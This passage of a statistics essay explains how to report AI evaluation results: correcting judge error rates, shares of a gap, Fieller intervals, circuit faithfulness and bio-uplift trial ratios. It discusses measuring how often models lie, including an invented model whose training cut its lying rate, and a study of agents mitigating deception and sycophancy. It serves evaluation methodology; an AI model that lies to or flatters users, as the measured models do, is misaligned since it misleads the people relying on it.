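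False alarms raise the observed rate, and misses lower it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the true rate at which the two cancel out, which in the notation above is *f*/(*f* + 1 − *d*). For the invented judge this is 0.03/0.13, or 23%. If a model lies less often than that, the judge overstates how often it lies.

The choice of target now matters a great deal because the team can compare the observed fall in the lying rate, from 12% to 6%, with three different gaps.

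| Target | Calculation | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (12 − 6)/(12 − 0) | 50% |
| 3%, the score of a fully honest model | (12 − 6)/(12 − 3) | 67% |
| 4%, the score of the reference model | (12 − 6)/(12 − 4) | 75% |

The first figure measures progress towards a score that no model is likely to get from this judge. The second is the share of the original model's lies that disappeared. The third measures the treated model's progress towards a real model trained on honest answers. Either of the last two can be the headline metric if the team names the target.

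### When judge error cancels

The 75% figure has an advantage that is easy to overlook. If the same judge scores all three models and makes errors at the same rates on each, its errors have no effect on the share. With subscripts for the original, treated and reference models,

$$\frac{\text{obs}_o - \text{obs}_t}{\text{obs}_o - \text{obs}_r} = \frac{(d - f)(t_o - t_t)}{(d - f)(t_o - t_r)} = \frac{t_o - t_t}{t_o - t_r}$$

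Subtracting one score from another removes the false-alarm rate, and the division removes *d* − *f*. This works only if both reference points are measured. The judge hasn't scored a target of zero, so that target doesn't include the 3% false-alarm rate present in the other scores, and subtraction can't remove that rate.

A plain ratio has the same weakness. The treated model's observed rate of lying is half the original's (6/12), but its true rate is about a third of the original's (about 3.4% against 10.3%). False alarms cause this difference because they add nearly the same amount to both observed rates. Misses alone would shrink both rates by the same factor, which would leave the ratio unchanged.

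The assumption of equal error rates needs checking. Suppose the judge catches 90% of lies from the original and reference models but only 60% of lies from the treated model, because training changed its style. The treated model's true lying rate is then about 5.3%, and the share of the gap falls from 0.75 to 0.55. Refusals can also break the assumption. If the judge never flags a refusal, a model that declines half its questions has a floor of 1.5% instead of 3%.

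### Correcting for the judge

To estimate the true rate, researchers turn the formula round:

$$t = \frac{\text{observed rate} - f}{d - f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for AI judges, assuming *d* is larger than *f*. The estimator turns the team's 12%, 6% and 4% into 10.3%, 3.4% and 1.1%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the judge flags lies and honest answers at similar rates. If a judge flags 55% of lies and 45% of honest answers, the observed rate can range only from 45% to 55%. An error of one point in the observed rate then becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected rate.

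Researchers also have to estimate *d* and *f*, usually from answers that people have labelled by hand, and those estimates have errors of their own. Lee and colleagues take them into account:

$$\text{variance of } t = \frac{\dfrac{\text{obs}(1 - \text{obs})}{n} + (1 - t)^2\,\dfrac{f(1 - f)}{m_0} + t^2\,\dfrac{d(1 - d)}{m_1}}{(d - f)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of answers in the test, *m*₀ the number of hand-labelled honest answers and *m*₁ the number of hand-labelled lies. The first term treats the answers as independent, so a team with repeated answers should replace it with one based on its scenarios.

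Suppose the team estimated its judge's error rates from 100 honest answers and 100 lies. Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate contributes a standard error of 1.9 points to the treated model's corrected lying rate of 3.4%, while uncertainty about the detection rate contributes only 0.1 points. When lying is rare, the team should therefore use most of its labelling budget on honest answers. Labelling 1,000 of them would cut the 1.9 points to 0.6. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample first and using its error rates to decide how many more answers of each kind to label.

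They also show that the estimator stays unbiased when lies are more common in the labelled set than in the test, whereas some rival methods become biased. But it requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explicitly states the same assumption for reusing one labelled set across several models. The study of AI reviewers applied its judge's error rates to pairs of human reviews, although its labelled set contained no such pairs. It describes the assumption that the rates apply to them as plausible but untested.

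An observed rate outside the reachable range may mean the error rates are wrong. In the 36 ordinary scenarios of the invented case, the judge flagged 2.7% of answers, so the corrected lying rate is −0.4%. That is close enough to zero to be chance, and Lee and colleagues would report it as zero. Scenarios A to D are more suspicious, because the judge flagged 96 of the original model's 100 answers there but supposedly catches only 90% of lies. Even if all 100 answers were lies, it would flag 96 or more only about 2% of the time. The judge probably catches more lies in those scenarios than elsewhere, so the team should measure its error rates there separately.

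If nobody has measured the judge's detection rate, no formula can recover the true rate from an observed rate of zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customers' transactions, reports a batch in which the judge flagged nothing. Elsewhere in the study, the judge caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. The paper concludes that without human labels, a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate. This is right, because a judge that never flags anything would report 0% whatever the true rate was.

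If the judge's detection rate is known, a result of zero flags can still put an upper limit on the true failure rate. By the rule of three, zero flags in 300 independent units imply that the judge flags fewer than about 1% of units. If the judge catches one failure in five, the true failure rate is below about 5%.

### Chance levels and human baselines

A model that guesses blindly on a four-option multiple-choice test scores 25% on average. Researchers can allow for this by reporting the score as a share of the gap between chance and a perfect score. A score of 40% is then 15/75, or 20%, of the way from chance to perfect. The chance level depends heavily on the question format. If a question contains five true-or-false claims and the model must judge all five correctly, blind guessing succeeds 1 time in 32, or about 3%.

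The chance level isn't a true floor, because a model can score below it. A model that scores far below chance must know many of the right answers to avoid them so reliably. The chance level also depends on the metric. On R-Judge, for example, a model with no skill can get an F1 of 0.69.

Models often exceed human baselines, so these baselines should not be treated as ceilings. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. Anthropic set its threshold at that figure. By the time it tested Opus 4, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already exceeded the threshold, so Anthropic called the test saturated.

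Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake. The best score at the time was 43.8%, from OpenAI's o3, and they found it implausible that faulty questions accounted for the rest. Opus 4.5 later scored 47.7%, so o3 had not reached the highest achievable score.

In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic distinguishes tests that can rule a danger out from tests that can rule it in. A model that scores below the virologists' 22.1% probably lacks their knowledge, so that threshold can help rule the danger out. Once every new model scores above it, the threshold is no longer useful, but the test can still show which of two models knows more virology.

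Using a human baseline as the top of a gap is misleading when a model can exceed it. Opus 4.5 scored 216% of what the virologists did, a figure that reflects their score more than the model's distance from any limit. A guess at a human baseline is even weaker. For one set of creative biology questions, the test's developers expected experts to score about 10%. Biology PhDs later scored 14% on part of the set, and Opus 4.5 scored 52% on the whole set.

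### Noise ceilings

Neuroscientists have a standard way to work out how well a perfect model could predict a neuron's responses. When they show an animal the same picture twice, the same neuron responds differently each time. No model based only on the picture can predict that difference, so even a perfect model's predictions will not correlate perfectly with the recordings. The highest expected correlation is called the noise ceiling.

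Spearman's formula for weakened correlations gives its value. A perfect model's true correlation with the neuron's typical response is 1, and its predictions contain no noise, which leaves

$$\text{noise ceiling} = \sqrt{\text{reliability of the recordings}}$$

If the recordings have a reliability of 0.49, the ceiling on a model's correlation with them is 0.7. A model that correlates with them at 0.6 looks mediocre, but it accounts for 0.36 of the variance, which is 73% of the possible 0.49.

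The ceiling is itself an estimate, which researchers commonly make by correlating one half of the repeated recordings with the other, then adjusting upwards because each half is noisier than the whole. With few repeats, the estimate may be too low, and a good model can then score above it. When the data come from several people, researchers often bracket the ceiling by comparing each person with the average of the others for a low estimate, and with the average of everyone, including that person, for a high one.

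The same calculation gives the ceiling for an AI judge's correlation with human ratings. Suppose two people rate the same answers, and their ratings correlate at only 0.64 because each makes independent errors. A judge that scored every answer at its true quality would correlate with either rater at √0.64, or 0.8, which is the ceiling. The 0.64 is a human baseline, because it is what another person would achieve. If the raters share a bias, their errors are no longer independent, and a judge can raise its score by reproducing the bias.

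### The gap to perfect performance

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that copies of Claude had closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a "theoretical perfect score" on ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes the experiment. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and received the model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks before trying again. The result on each benchmark was the share of the gap closed between the untrained model's score and an optimum fixed at 1, the top of the scale. The headline figure for each failure is the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero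 if even one benchmark score fails to improve.

Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model's score, which served as the lower reference, was between 0.05 and 0.9. A score above 0.9 would have left too little room for improvement, and a score near zero might have meant that the model lacked some ability rather than that it was misaligned.

The optimum is more doubtful, since even a perfect model may be unable to score 1. One hallucination benchmark uses a trained detector to find claims that a source doesn't support, and the untrained model scored 0.577 on it. If the detector wrongly failed 10% of faithful answers, the best reachable score would be 0.9, and a method that raised the model's score to 0.85 would close 65% of the gap to 1 but 85% of the gap to 0.9. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 responses by hand before accepting a benchmark. This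 check would expose a badly broken scorer, but a scorer that wrongly failed 5% of good responses would show no error in 25 of them about 28% of the time.

An optimum that is too high makes the share look smaller than it is, so an unreachable optimum can't account for the gains. In every category, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. But an unreachable optimum makes comparisons between categories less reliable. The failure with a 26% share may be harder to fix than the one with 96%, or its benchmarks may have lower ceilings.

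A trial on a larger model supplied a measured reference point. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. If the released model is the upper reference, Sonnet 5 closed 65/72 of the gap, or 90%. Both figures are correct, but the second is more practical because it measures how close Sonnet 5's cheaper method came to Anthropic's full training.

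The study's human baseline is a weaker reference point. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed an average of 20%. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' figure comes from the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues rightly decline to treat this as a direct comparison. Researchers who had feedback might close much more of the gap.

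The study's least convincing reference point is its threshold for harm to general ability. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% interval on some capability test lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method fails only if a score drops by about 11 to 13 points. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell in all ten categories, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, yet every reported method passed. An ordinary test of the difference between two scores would require a drop of only roughly 8 to 9 points, about 0.7 times as large, so the larger losses would probably have been statistically significant. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged. Their summary that the methods "largely" preserve general capability is therefore generous, at least for following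 instructions.

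## Ratios and shares of a gap

Scores from different tests rarely share a scale. Five more points may mean a great deal on a test where the best models score 20%, and little on one where they score 90%. Some measurements, such as the internal scores a language model gives to possible next words, have no natural unit. Dividing by a baseline or a gap makes such results comparable and easy to read, as in "2.5 times as good" or "75% of the gap closed". But a reader who sees only the ratio can't tell whether a high value comes from a large numerator or a small denominator.

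### Small gaps

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, tried to keep a strong model from learning its weak teacher's mistakes. They trained it only on questions that the teacher answered consistently. The improved model then labelled the discarded questions, and they trained a fresh copy on its most consistent answers together with the first set. With two DeepSeek models and 500 problems from MATH, a hard mathematics test, this method scored 21.8%, which they report as a PGR of 126.83%. Their accuracies and shares imply a floor of 11.4% and a "ceiling" of 19.6%:

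$$\frac{21.8 - 11.4}{19.6 - 11.4} = \frac{10.4}{8.2} = 1.27$$

The share can exceed 100% here because the "ceiling" is a measured baseline that another training method can beat. But the share is imprecise because the gap is small. On 500 questions, 8.2 points is 41 questions, so each question is worth 2.4 points of PGR, and the method beat the ceiling by 11 questions. If the three models' answers were independent, the 95% interval for the share would be 72% to 255%. The real interval is probably narrower because the models answered the same questions, but calculating it would require the question-by-question results.

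A small gap also makes gains in PGR look larger, so a method can have its larger accuracy gain on one test and its larger PGR gain on another. On GSM8K, an easier mathematics test, the implied gap for the same two models is 27.3 points, and the method beat ordinary weak-to-strong training by about 10.5 points of accuracy and 39 points of PGR. On MATH, it gained only 5 points of accuracy but 61 points of PGR.

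The share can change even if the method's score doesn't. If the weak teacher had scored 15.4% on MATH, the method's score of 21.8% would have given a share of 6.4/4.2, or 152%. If instead better training on correct answers had raised the ceiling to 25%, the share would have been 10.4/13.6, or 76%. So a team that puts little effort into training its ceiling model will report a higher share.

### A baseline on both sides of the division

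In a share of a gap, the original model's score appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose that in the invented case a training method has no effect, and the true lying rates are 12% for the original and treated models and 4% for the reference model. If the original model happens to score 13%, the method seems to close (13 − 12)/(13 − 4), or 11%, of the gap. If it happens to score 11%, the method seems to widen the gap by 14%.

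If the team measures the baseline only once, any error in that measurement affects every method compared with it. Five useless methods could all appear to work, and their agreement would look like confirmation. The team should measure the baseline more times than any single method because every comparison uses it.

A shared denominator can also create a correlation between two ratios. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide for psychologists and neuroscientists, retells an example invented by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. A researcher wants to know whether storks bring babies. Larger counties have more women, and so more babies, as well as more storks. To correct for this, the researcher divides the numbers of babies and storks by the number of women. The two rates are strongly correlated, although the number of women alone predicts the number of babies almost perfectly.

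The correction fails because babies aren't proportional to women in these data. The line that relates them would give about 10 babies in a county with no women, so small counties have a high birth rate and, for a similar reason, a high stork rate. In general, if three unrelated quantities vary by similar percentages, dividing two of them by the third produces a correlation of about 0.5 between the two ratios. A team that divides two safety scores by the same capability score can therefore find a correlation across models even if the two scores are unrelated.

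### Averaging before or after dividing

A team can average the numerators and denominators over its units and then divide, or it can calculate a ratio for each unit and average the ratios. The two methods can give very different results.

In scenarios A to D of the invented case, the gap is 80 points. The treated model's lying rate fell by 28 points in A and B and by 92 in C and D, so the shares are 0.35, 0.35, 1.15 and 1.15, and their average is 0.75. This average matches the headline figure only because the gap is the same in all four scenarios. In the other 36, the models lie equally often, so the share is 0/0, which is undefined.

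Now suppose that in one ordinary scenario the original model tells one lie, the treated model two and the reference model none. The share there is (1 − 2)/(1 − 0), or −1. Adding this scenario to the other four lowers the average of the shares from 0.75 to 0.40, whereas the ratio of the averages falls only to 0.73. The average of the shares falls further because it gives a gap of one lie the same weight as a gap of 20.

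Franz found that almost all the example studies he collected had averaged individual ratios. In his simulations with normally distributed data, this average varied much more than the ratio of the averages. It was also biased, upwards or downwards depending on how noisy the denominator was. Collecting more data made the confidence intervals less trustworthy, because they narrowed around a wrong value. Trimming the extreme ratios reduced the scatter but left the bias.

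### Fieller's interval

The statistician E. C. Fieller worked out how to put a confidence interval on a ratio of averages. Suppose researchers measure a numerator *y* and a denominator *x* on each unit and obtain the averages *ȳ* and *x̄*. They want the true ratio ρ. Ratios have badly behaved distributions, so Fieller used a difference instead. If ρ is the true ratio, then *ȳ* − ρ*x̄* is zero apart from noise, and it follows a bell curve if the two averages do. Dividing it by its standard error gives

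$$T = \frac{\bar y - \rho \bar x}{\sqrt{s_y^2 - 2\rho s_{xy} + \rho^2 s_x^2}}$$

where *s_y* and *s_x* are the standard errors of the two averages and *s_xy* is their covariance. The 95% interval contains every value of ρ for which *T* lies between −*t* and *t*. Here *t* is the usual cut-off, which is 1.96 for large samples and higher for small ones. Squaring both sides turns this condition into a quadratic inequality:

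$$(\bar x^2 - t^2 s_x^2)\,\rho^2 - 2(\bar x \bar y - t^2 s_{xy})\,\rho + (\bar y^2 - t^2 s_y^2) \le 0$$

Its two solutions are the limits of the interval:

$$\rho = \frac{(\bar x \bar y - t^2 s_{xy}) \pm \sqrt{(\bar x \bar y - t^2 s_{xy})^2 - (\bar x^2 - t^2 s_x^2)(\bar y^2 - t^2 s_y^2)}}{\bar x^2 - t^2 s_x^2}$$

The sign of the formula's denominator determines whether the interval is finite. If *x̄* is more than *t* standard errors from zero, that denominator is positive, and the interval contains the values between the two limits. If *x̄* is closer to zero, the interval is unbounded. It then includes all numbers outside a middle range or, if the ratio's numerator is also too uncertain, all numbers.

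An unbounded confidence interval for a ratio is the correct result when the data allow a true denominator of zero, because they then allow a ratio of any size. Von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, cite proofs that any method which always returns a finite interval can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. For this reason, they rule out resampling the ratio directly. Franz also notes that if researchers report a ratio only when its interval is finite, the confidence level among the reported ratios can be arbitrarily low.

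If the data don't follow a bell curve, one option is to resample *T* instead of the ratio and then solve the same quadratic. A cruder method, which von Luxburg and Franz justify, is to calculate a 97.5% interval for each average and divide every value in one by every value in the other. The result covers the true ratio at least 95% of the time, however the two averages are related. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) gives finite intervals that are valid for small samples without assuming a bell curve, but only up to a limited confidence level.

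Fieller's method is often unnecessary. According to Franz, simpler approximations work well when the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of its average. When the standard error is larger relative to the average, they can be badly wrong. Franz recalculated the confidence limits for one published ratio and found an upper limit of 498 with Fieller's method, while every other method gave one below 10.

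### The Opus 4 ratio

Claude Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was just below Anthropic's limit of 2.8 for acceptable risk. The system card gives the two groups' scores as 25% and 63%, each ± 13 points. The uncertainty in the ratio depends heavily on what the ± 13 represents.

Suppose 13 points is the standard deviation of individual scores, and each group had nine people. The standard error of each average is then 13/√9, or 4.3 points. The groups contained different people, so the covariance is zero, and the cut-off for two groups of nine is 2.12. Fieller's interval runs from about 1.8 to 4.1, and the limit of 2.8 is well inside it. Anthropic was therefore right not to treat 2.53 as safely below the limit. With the same averages and spread, distinguishing 2.53 from 2.8 would have required about 117 people in each group.

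The usual approximation, which puts the same margin on both sides of the ratio, gives an interval of 1.5 to 3.5. It passes Franz's test, since 4.3 is well under a third of 25. But its upper end, which matters most in a safety test, is more than half a point too low.

If the ± 13 is instead a standard error, the control score is only 1.9 standard errors (25/13) from zero, so Fieller's interval for the ratio is unbounded. Since scores can't be negative, the data would be compatible with any ratio from about 1 upwards.

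### The 75% in the invented case

For the invented team, *y* is the fall in lying from the original to the treated model in each scenario, and *x* is the fall from the original to the reference model. Over the 40 scenarios, *ȳ* is 6 points with a standard error of 3.31, *x̄* is 8 points with a standard error of 3.84, and the covariance is 11.08. The cut-off is 2.02. The denominator of Fieller's formula is 64 − 60.4, or about 3.6, which is just large enough for *x̄* to count as different from zero. Fieller's interval runs from −1.0 to 2.5, so the team can't rule out that the method increased lying, or that it reduced lying more than twice as much as training on honest answers did.

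Resampling the scenarios gives a much narrower interval. The ordinary scenarios add nothing to either average, so in every resample the share is a weighted average of 0.35 and 1.15, with weights that depend on how often the draw included A or B and how often C or D. The share can never leave that range. About one resample in nine includes A or B but neither C nor D, and as many include C or D but neither A nor B. The middle 95% therefore runs from exactly 0.35 to exactly 1.15. (Another 1.5% of the resamples include none of the four, so they have no share at all.)

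The two methods disagree because resampling can only recombine the scenarios that the team wrote. If a fifth tempting scenario would have given a share of −0.5, no resample can include it. Fieller's method allows for unseen scenarios, but with so few informative ones it can exclude almost no values. It excludes a value only when *T* exceeds 2.02, and when 36 of 40 scenarios contribute zero, *T* cannot exceed 2√(39/36), or 2.08, however large the effects in the other four.

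The interval is therefore finite partly by chance. The reference model told four lies in each of the four scenarios. If it had told all 16 in scenario D, its overall lying rate would still be 4% and the headline would still be 0.75, but the interval would be unbounded.

Neither method is reliable here. Fieller's method assumes that the averages follow a bell curve, which is doubtful when four values are large and the other 36 are zero. The team can answer a narrower question more usefully by treating tempting scenarios as the population of interest and averaging the four shares. With a cut-off of 3.18 for four units, this gives 0.75 ± 0.73. This interval still assumes a bell curve, and it depends on picking the four scenarios after seeing the data.

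| Claim about | Method | Interval for the share |
|---|---|---|
| The pool the 40 scenarios came from | Fieller | −1.0 to 2.5 |
| The same pool | Resampling scenarios | 0.35 to 1.15 |
| Tempting scenarios like A to D | Average of four shares | 0.02 to 1.48 |
| These 40 scenarios and no others | Fieller, with answer noise only | about 0.6 to 1.0 |

The four scenarios do support a descriptive claim. The treated model lied less than the original in each, closing about a third of the gap in A and B and slightly more than all of it in C and D.

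### Circuit faithfulness

Research on circuits uses the same kind of formula. To test whether a circuit accounts for a behaviour, researchers ablate (overwrite) everything outside the circuit as the model runs and measure the share of the model's performance that remains. They call this share "faithfulness", but it is unrelated to the faithfulness of a chain of thought.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the most studied circuit in a language model. In a sentence where Mary and John go shopping and John buys flowers for somebody, GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". Its preference for Mary over John is the difference between its internal scores for the two names, and the circuit's faithfulness is its own preference as a percentage of the full model's. The team that discovered the circuit had reported a faithfulness of 87%.

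Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and the model the same and changed only the ablation. Scores rose substantially when they overwrote the connections outside the circuit instead of whole components, and the median was well over 100% in the version that best represents the discoverers' hypothesis. Scores fell when the researchers overwrote activations at every word position instead of only at the positions outside the circuit, and tended to fall when they used activations from a different sentence instead of an average over many. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. If the discoverers had seen such results, they would have had much less confidence in their circuit and might have chosen different connections.

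The order of averaging and dividing also affected the result. The discoverers averaged first, but calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave substantially higher figures. A few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model gave the two names nearly equal probability. Even without these outliers, scores varied widely between sentences, so an average near 100% can result from much higher and lower scores that cancel out.

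A faithfulness of 120% means that the rest of the model was weakening the behaviour, so the circuit differs from the full model about as much as one that scores 80%. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for this field, therefore uses two measures, one on which higher is better and one on which any departure from 1 counts against the circuit. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), a study of refusal and sycophancy, reports values above 100% as overshoot without capping them at 100%. It calls a circuit faithful if it scores 85% or more, which is a strange rule without an upper limit, since a circuit at 300% would pass.

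Many studies also subtract a floor, the performance that remains when they ablate the whole model, from both the numerator and the denominator. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) averages both differences over all inputs before dividing, which prevents single inputs from dominating. The floor still depends on the choice of ablation, so that choice affects both parts of the ratio.

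Miller and colleagues argue that there is no one correct ablation, because the choice partly defines the task. They studied tiny models built to follow a known algorithm. In one model, a connection carries only the positions of the words, which are the same in every input. The connection seems unnecessary when it is overwritten with activations from another input, which preserve this information, but essential when it is overwritten with zeros, which destroy it. Three automatic search methods had appeared to miss parts of the true circuits, but they recovered the circuits perfectly once the definition of the true circuit used the same ablation as the search. Reports of a faithfulness score should therefore always state the ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) goes further and measures the same components under removal and under two directions of overwriting.

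Avoiding division doesn't solve this problem. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored circuits by how closely their output probabilities matched the full model's, which involves no ratio. They then compared pairs of equal-sized circuits on how well each reproduced the model's behaviour on new inputs. Among circuits found by four automatic methods, the worse circuit got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. In a separate test, they made small and large edits to known circuits. For a circuit that completes a range of years with a later year, the worse version got the better score in 4.4% of pairs when they replaced activations with those from other inputs, and in 53.4% when they replaced them with zeros. Their check of behaviour also used activations from other inputs, which somewhat favours that ablation in the comparison, but a score that is wrong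 about half the time is no use for choosing between circuits.

Sometimes the denominator is small for reasons that researchers can't change. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, studied models that judge whether two passages have the same author. They gave a model a passage by the wrong author, replaced the activations in one layer with those from a passage by the right author, and measured how much of the difference between the two scores this recovered. One type of model produced scores in a narrow range, so the difference, which was the denominator, was often close to zero, and tiny changes in score became enormous percentages.

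For their main results, Kulumba and colleagues switched to a rank measure, the share of cases in which the altered model still ranks the right author's passage above the wrong one's. Chance is 0.5, and the measure always falls between 0 and 1, but it ignores whether the right passage wins narrowly or easily. They also included only cases that the unaltered model had ranked correctly. In the hardest group, this left one model with 28 of 50 cases, so its results there describe only the cases it ranked correctly before it was altered.

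### The wet-lab trial

Uplift ratios are unstable when few people succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help people with little laboratory experience do laboratory work that could be misused. Over eight weeks, 153 participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

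The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If one more person had succeeded with a language model and one fewer without, the ratio would have been 1.23. The trial therefore counts against a very large uplift on the whole sequence, such as a fivefold one, but it doesn't show that the models were useless, let alone harmful.

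Success on single tasks was more common, and the language-model group did better on four of the five. The largest effect was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. The estimated uplift was 1.42-fold for a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.32-fold for the three core tasks together (0.69 to 2.35).

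The pooled estimate uses more of the data, so it is probably the better guide to how much the models helped. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and five tasks are a small sample for predicting the effect on a typical task. People with language models also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps. This supports a modest benefit, but not any particular ratio. These results apply to models from mid-2025, when the trial took place.

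### Choosing a measure

The same results can look quite different on different scales, as two outcomes from the trial show.

| | Three core tasks | Cell culture |
|---|---|---|
| With language models | 4 of 77 | 53 of 77 |
| Internet only | 5 of 76 | 42 of 76 |
| Difference in success rate | −1.4 points | +13.6 points |
| Ratio of success rates | 0.79 | 1.25 |
| Log of that ratio | −0.24 | 0.22 |
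| Ratio of failure rates | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| Odds ratio for success | 0.78 | 1.79 |

The two effects are about equal in size and opposite in direction on the log scale, but one is about ten times as large as the other when they are measured as differences.

A difference is the right metric when the question is how many more people would succeed, or how many fewer lies users would read. It needs no division, so it works even when the baseline is zero. But the same difference can mean different things at different baselines. In a post for METR, a co-author of the trial gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. That uplift would more than triple a baseline success rate of 6.6%, but would raise a baseline of 55.3% by only about a quarter.

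A ratio is appropriate when the effect multiplies the baseline and the baseline is well above zero. For example, if a model makes each attempt twice as likely to succeed, the expected number of successes doubles, whatever the number of attempts. But the ratio's upper limit depends on the baseline, as in the Opus 4 trial, and the ratio changes if one counts failures instead of successes. In cell culture, language models raised successes by 25% and cut failures by 30%, and neither figure is more correct than the other.

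Ratios are best combined or plotted as logs. If a treatment doubles the score on one task and halves it on another, the average ratio is 1.25, which suggests a gain. The logs average to zero, which corresponds to a ratio of 1, or no change. Logs also make intervals easier to read. The trial's interval from 0.24 to 2.62 looks lopsided around 0.79, but each end differs from 0.79 by a factor of about 3.3, so the interval is roughly symmetric on a log scale. A ratio of zero has no log, so this method can't be used when one group has no successes.

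An odds ratio compares the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) between two conditions. It treats successes and failures alike, because the odds ratio for failure is 1 divided by the odds ratio for success, and it has no upper limit, whatever the baseline. These properties make it the natural choice for statistical models of yes/no outcomes, particularly when baselines vary widely. It is a poor headline when success is common, because readers will take 1.79 to mean that success was 79% more likely, when the true increase was 25%. When success is rare, as with the three core tasks, the odds ratio and the ordinary ratio are almost equal.

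A share of a gap is the right metric when both ends of the gap are measured scores that mean something to the reader and the gap is large compared with its standard error. Franz's rule of thumb is that the standard error should be less than a third of the gap. The invented team's gap of 8 points has a standard error of 3.8, which is too large, so the team's headline should be the fall in the lying rate from 12% to 6%, with the interval for that fall. If the upper end of a gap is debatable, a second comparison can help. *Discrepancies are Virtue* studies the PGR alongside an "outperforming ratio" whose baseline is a strong model trained on a small set of real labels.

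## Averages, cut-offs and best-of-many scores

Before researchers can take a difference or a ratio, they have to reduce many scores to one. They usually average the scores, count how many pass a cut-off, or report the best. Any of these rules can turn accurate scores into a misleading number.

### Gains and losses that cancel

Suppose that in the invented case the training had cut the lies in scenarios C and D from 24 to 1, left A and B unchanged, and caused 46 new lies in the ordinary scenarios. The lying rate would still be 12% and the share of the gap would be 0, as if the training had done nothing.

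The same problem affects research on contamination, where test questions leak into a model's training data and the model answers them from memory. Some methods try to undo this by changing how the model picks its words, so that it scores as it would have without the leak. Researchers have judged these methods by comparing the model's average score with that of a clean model that never saw the questions. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two averages can match even when the method has failed on every question. For example, they match if the method leaves scores 20 points too high on half the questions and pushes them 20 points too low on the other half.

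Their alternative starts with each question's solve probability, which they estimate from 50 answers. If Δ is the treated model's solve probability minus the clean model's, the two measures over *N* questions are

$$\text{gap between averages} = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum \Delta\right| \qquad \text{average gap per question} = \frac{1}{N}\sum |\Delta|$$

The measures differ only in the order of averaging and taking absolute values. Hou and colleagues compared them on a Llama-2 model that they had trained on half of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions.

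| Method | Gap between averages | Average gap per question | Average over difficulty bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.324 | 0.379 | 0.326 |
| LNE-blocking | 0.021 | 0.188 | 0.293 |
| RailCap | 0.079 | 0.163 | 0.191 |
| Fail every question | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.490 |

LNE-blocking, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, looks almost perfect in the first column because its excesses and shortfalls nearly cancel. Averaged over all the questions, the excesses were 0.104 and the shortfalls 0.084.

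Hou and colleagues included the last row as a warning. It shows a method that makes the model fail every question. The clean model has a low probability of solving most questions, so this method is close to correct on most of them and beats no treatment even on the per-question measure. To prevent this, Hou and colleagues group the questions into bands by the clean model's solve probability, average within each band, and then average the bands.

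RailCap is the paper's own new method, but it also leads on the plain per-question average, so the choice of bands doesn't explain its success. The paper's claim that a perfect method would score zero holds only for exact probabilities. Two batches of 50 answers from the same clean model differed by an average of 0.041 per question, so a perfect method would score about 0.04.

### When the worst cases matter most

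An average is the wrong summary if most of the harm comes from a few cases. The treated model lies in 6% of its answers overall but in 68% of its answers in scenarios A and B. If those are the scenarios where a lie would do serious damage, the team should report the 68% as well.

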